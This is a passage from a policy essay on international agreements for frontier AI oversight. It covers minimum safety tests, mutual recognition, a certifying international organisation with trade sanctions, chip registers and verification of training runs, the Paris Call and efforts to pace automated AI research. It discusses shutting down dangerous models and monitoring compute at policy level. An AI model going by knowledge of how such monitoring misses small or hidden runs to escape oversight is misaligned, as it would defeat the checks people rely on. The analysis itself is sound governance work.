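A second gap is that regulators cannot recall model weights once the public can download them, and a foreign company with no European business could ignore a fine for publishing them. According to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, California's advisers want officials to be able to order a dangerous model shut down, but acknowledge that models already running on independent outside servers are hard to disable.

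Governments have deliberately left another gap in regulation. The AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found similar exclusions across the countries it covers. Governments often don't publish rules for military AI, so outsiders can't tell whether a country has any.

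For all of these activities, the countries at risk depend on the government of the country where the model is located. An agreement therefore matters most for them, though the military gap is probably the hardest to close.

### What an agreement could contain

Countries would find it easiest to agree on a set of minimum tests. They could require every frontier developer to test its models for loss-of-control risks and for help with biological weapons and serious hacking, using comparable tools and computing power. Each country could add tests of its own.

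Mutual recognition would reduce the number of reviews governments have to do. If six developers each release four models a year and five countries insist on their own review, their officials must do 120 reviews. If each country accepts the others' results, they need to do only 24, or about five per country. Developers would then try to choose the most lenient reviewer, as Gujarat's factories could when they hired their own auditors. To prevent that, the countries could assign reviews at random and have a second country repeat a few of them.

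Shared incident alerts would need even less political agreement. Countries could require whichever regulator first receives a report to warn any affected country within 48 hours, so that a government in Australia's position would not have to rely on the developer to tell it. The warning could leave out technical details that would help an attacker.

These measures don't give a government much reason to enforce them against its own companies. Trager and colleagues, two of whom worked at Microsoft, propose to solve this with trade. States would create an International AI Organization, modelled partly on the bodies that set standards for aviation and shipping. It would work as follows:

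1. Members agree on minimum standards for civilian frontier AI.
2. Each country writes them into its own law, and its own regulator supervises its companies. Countries without a capable regulator can ask the organisation to inspect for them.
3. The organisation certifies the country, not the company. It checks whether the law meets the standards and whether the country enforces it.
4. Members refuse imports of products that rely on AI from uncertified countries. They can also refuse to export specialised chips to those countries.
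5. A country can lose its own certificate if it doesn't apply these trade restrictions.

The last step addresses a common weakness of treaties, which is that each member usually hopes another will take the trouble to punish a violator. Here, a member that fails to punish risks losing its own access to AI markets. Trager and colleagues concede that an agreement this strict would be harder to launch and could unravel if one or two of the largest markets left.

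The scheme suits frontier AI because inspectors answer to the country they inspect, so neither the US nor China would have to let foreign officials into companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. This reduces the danger that a monitoring body becomes a way to steal secrets, but it relies on national regulators, which may protect their own countries' companies. The organisation would need to repeat some tests itself to check for this.

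The import ban would be hard to enforce. A customs officer can check where an aircraft part was made, but not which model wrote part of a program or designed a toy. A narrower ban on offering uncertified frontier models, and services that run on them, would be easier to enforce and cover most of the revenue.

The proposal's suggested licensing threshold is also dated. At 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold for its heavier duties, it would now cover even the small distilled model in the earlier example, though members were expected to adjust the figure.

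### Checking chips and data centres

An agreement on internal models would achieve little if a country could train one secretly. Dossier argues that this makes any deal with China useless, since AI doesn't emit gases that a satellite could detect. Satellites can't detect software, but the data centres that train frontier models are large buildings that give off heat and need power lines and cooling. One that uses as much electricity as a city would be hard to hide, though other governments would still have to work out what its chips were being used for.

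Because very few factories can make the most advanced chips, members of an international agreement could begin by registering each chip's serial number, owner and location when it leaves the factory. Trager and colleagues suggest exploring such a register. They would also require operators with more than about 1,000 data-centre chips to account for all of them and report customers who train frontier models.

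A trusted server can help to establish where a chip is by timing its reply to a random message, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the round trip from a server in Frankfurt takes 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away. A round trip to Malaysia would take more than 60 milliseconds. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip has moved, since the network may have caused the delay, and the method fails if someone extracts the key.

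Lau and colleagues report that Nvidia will require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are. They also describe how hard it is to track chips without such checks. Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, for suspected smuggling, and the department put the company on a trade blacklist only in November 2026.

*What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes checking what the chips are doing by having them occasionally record a fingerprint of the model weights in their memory. The developer would keep a detailed record of each training run. An inspector would compare this record with the fingerprints and repeat small parts of the run to see whether the fingerprints match.

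Suppose a data centre has 50,000 chips and its owner uses 5% of them for an undeclared run. An inspector who examines the records of 100 randomly chosen chips has a 99.4% chance of picking at least one of those involved (1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 0.994). This assumes that the owner can't tamper with the records and that every chip is on the register, so the inspection would miss a run on smuggled chips in another building.

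These methods are best at detecting large training runs. They are much worse at detecting a small model trained on a larger one's answers, or dangerous uses of a model that a country has declared. An agreement that relied only on monitoring chips would gradually become less effective as developers learned to do more with less computing power. An agreement would therefore also need inspectors, incident reports and protection for employees who speak up.

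### Where governments stand

The most recent joint text is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands signed it on 9 November 2026, along with ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to Haber's *Yapay zeka risklerine karşı ortak adım* (2026). The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating advanced models, accountability for everyone involved, and better information sharing and early warning. According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), the developers also agreed to disclose known risks and prepare ways to interrupt their models, and non-sensitive results would go into a public directory.

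These promises cover the minimum tests and alerts described above, but not the trade conditions or verification. The French presidency's announcement included no timetable or penalties. The US, China, Google and Meta are not on the list of signatories. Since the EU has only about 5% of the world's AI computing capacity, the governments that signed can inspect few frontier training runs and depend on the companies' promises, as voluntary frameworks do.

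Other governments may join later. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, took part in the meeting and wants to make AI a priority when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported closer cooperation on risk assessment but said that states could monitor models in different ways. Her position is compatible with certifying countries against shared minimum standards, but not with a single worldwide rulebook.

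Two weeks after the Paris Call, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop, within a year, a "globally inclusive and principles-based multilateral framework" for AI risks, backed by "independent and credible oversight", according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. He suggested starting with shared safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements. His term is about to end, so he can only recommend the task to his successor. HeadTopics' *UN chief Guterres calls for global AI risk management framework* describes international regulation as largely unrealistic while the US and China compete for the lead.

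In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which now has 1,386 signatories. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* quotes Leo Gao of OpenAI, who wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". These employees are describing the problem in the two-developer game.

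The signatories asked for the ability to slow down, not an immediate slowdown. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. But the signatories disagree about what should follow. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he prefers a plan to a panicked response. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, would prefer that the companies design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government steps in.

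*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) went further than the statement. It called in September for a slowdown to start immediately, so that work on preventing harm could keep up.

Congress has produced one direct response, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, introduced by Democrat George Whitesides and Republican Pat Harrigan. It would have CAISI track how far models can do AI research by themselves (Office of Rep. George Whitesides' *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*). CAISI could ask developers for internal figures, such as how much work their models complete without human review. The bill builds on voluntary testing agreements and has no international provisions, but countries negotiating a slowdown would need figures like these to define what they want to slow.

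The Trump administration has preferred voluntary commitments at home and avoided broad international declarations. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, the US refused to sign a joint statement on AI that China and dozens of other countries supported. In July 2025, China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly based in Shanghai. Supporting a new body requires little of China, though, and it has not offered to let outsiders check its developers. Its draft export controls would at least give its officials a way to enforce an agreement.

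The United States and China already agreed in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The Korea Times suggests extending existing talks between the US Treasury and Chinese economic planners to cover loss of control and self-improving AI. In September 2026, the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* reported that fears of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for the leaders' next meeting. Two months later, neither country had signed the Paris Call.

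### Whether national rules should wait

Dossier's argument against an international agreement also applies to acting alone, because if nobody can verify what Chinese developers do, restraint slows only the US. The article compares this with the Paris climate agreement, under which it says the US promised immediate cuts while China let its emissions keep rising. A country that has already restricted its own companies may also have less to offer in exchange for another country's restraint.

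This argument is stronger the more a rule slows developers down. The best closed models are only months ahead of the best open ones, most of which are Chinese. If developers kept working during reviews, a 30-day review before each release would shorten that lead by at most 30 days in total. Incident reports and inspections would hardly affect the lead, while a year-long halt to training would probably eliminate it. It therefore makes sense to wait for an international agreement before imposing a long slowdown, but not before requiring monitoring.

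National monitoring also helps make an international agreement possible. A country can't share test results if nobody there tests models, and it can't prove that it enforces a standard if it has no regulator. Trager and colleagues therefore propose starting with domestic regulators and having a small group of countries begin before everyone has agreed. They add that companies under strict rules often lobby for the same rules abroad, and cite American industry's support for the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer.

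A law could require testing, reporting and inspection immediately, but let officials impose stricter limits on automated AI research only once other major AI countries have adopted equivalent limits and let others check them. The country could then offer its own stricter limits in negotiations, which would give rivals something to gain by agreeing. It would also already have inspectors who know how to check a data centre.
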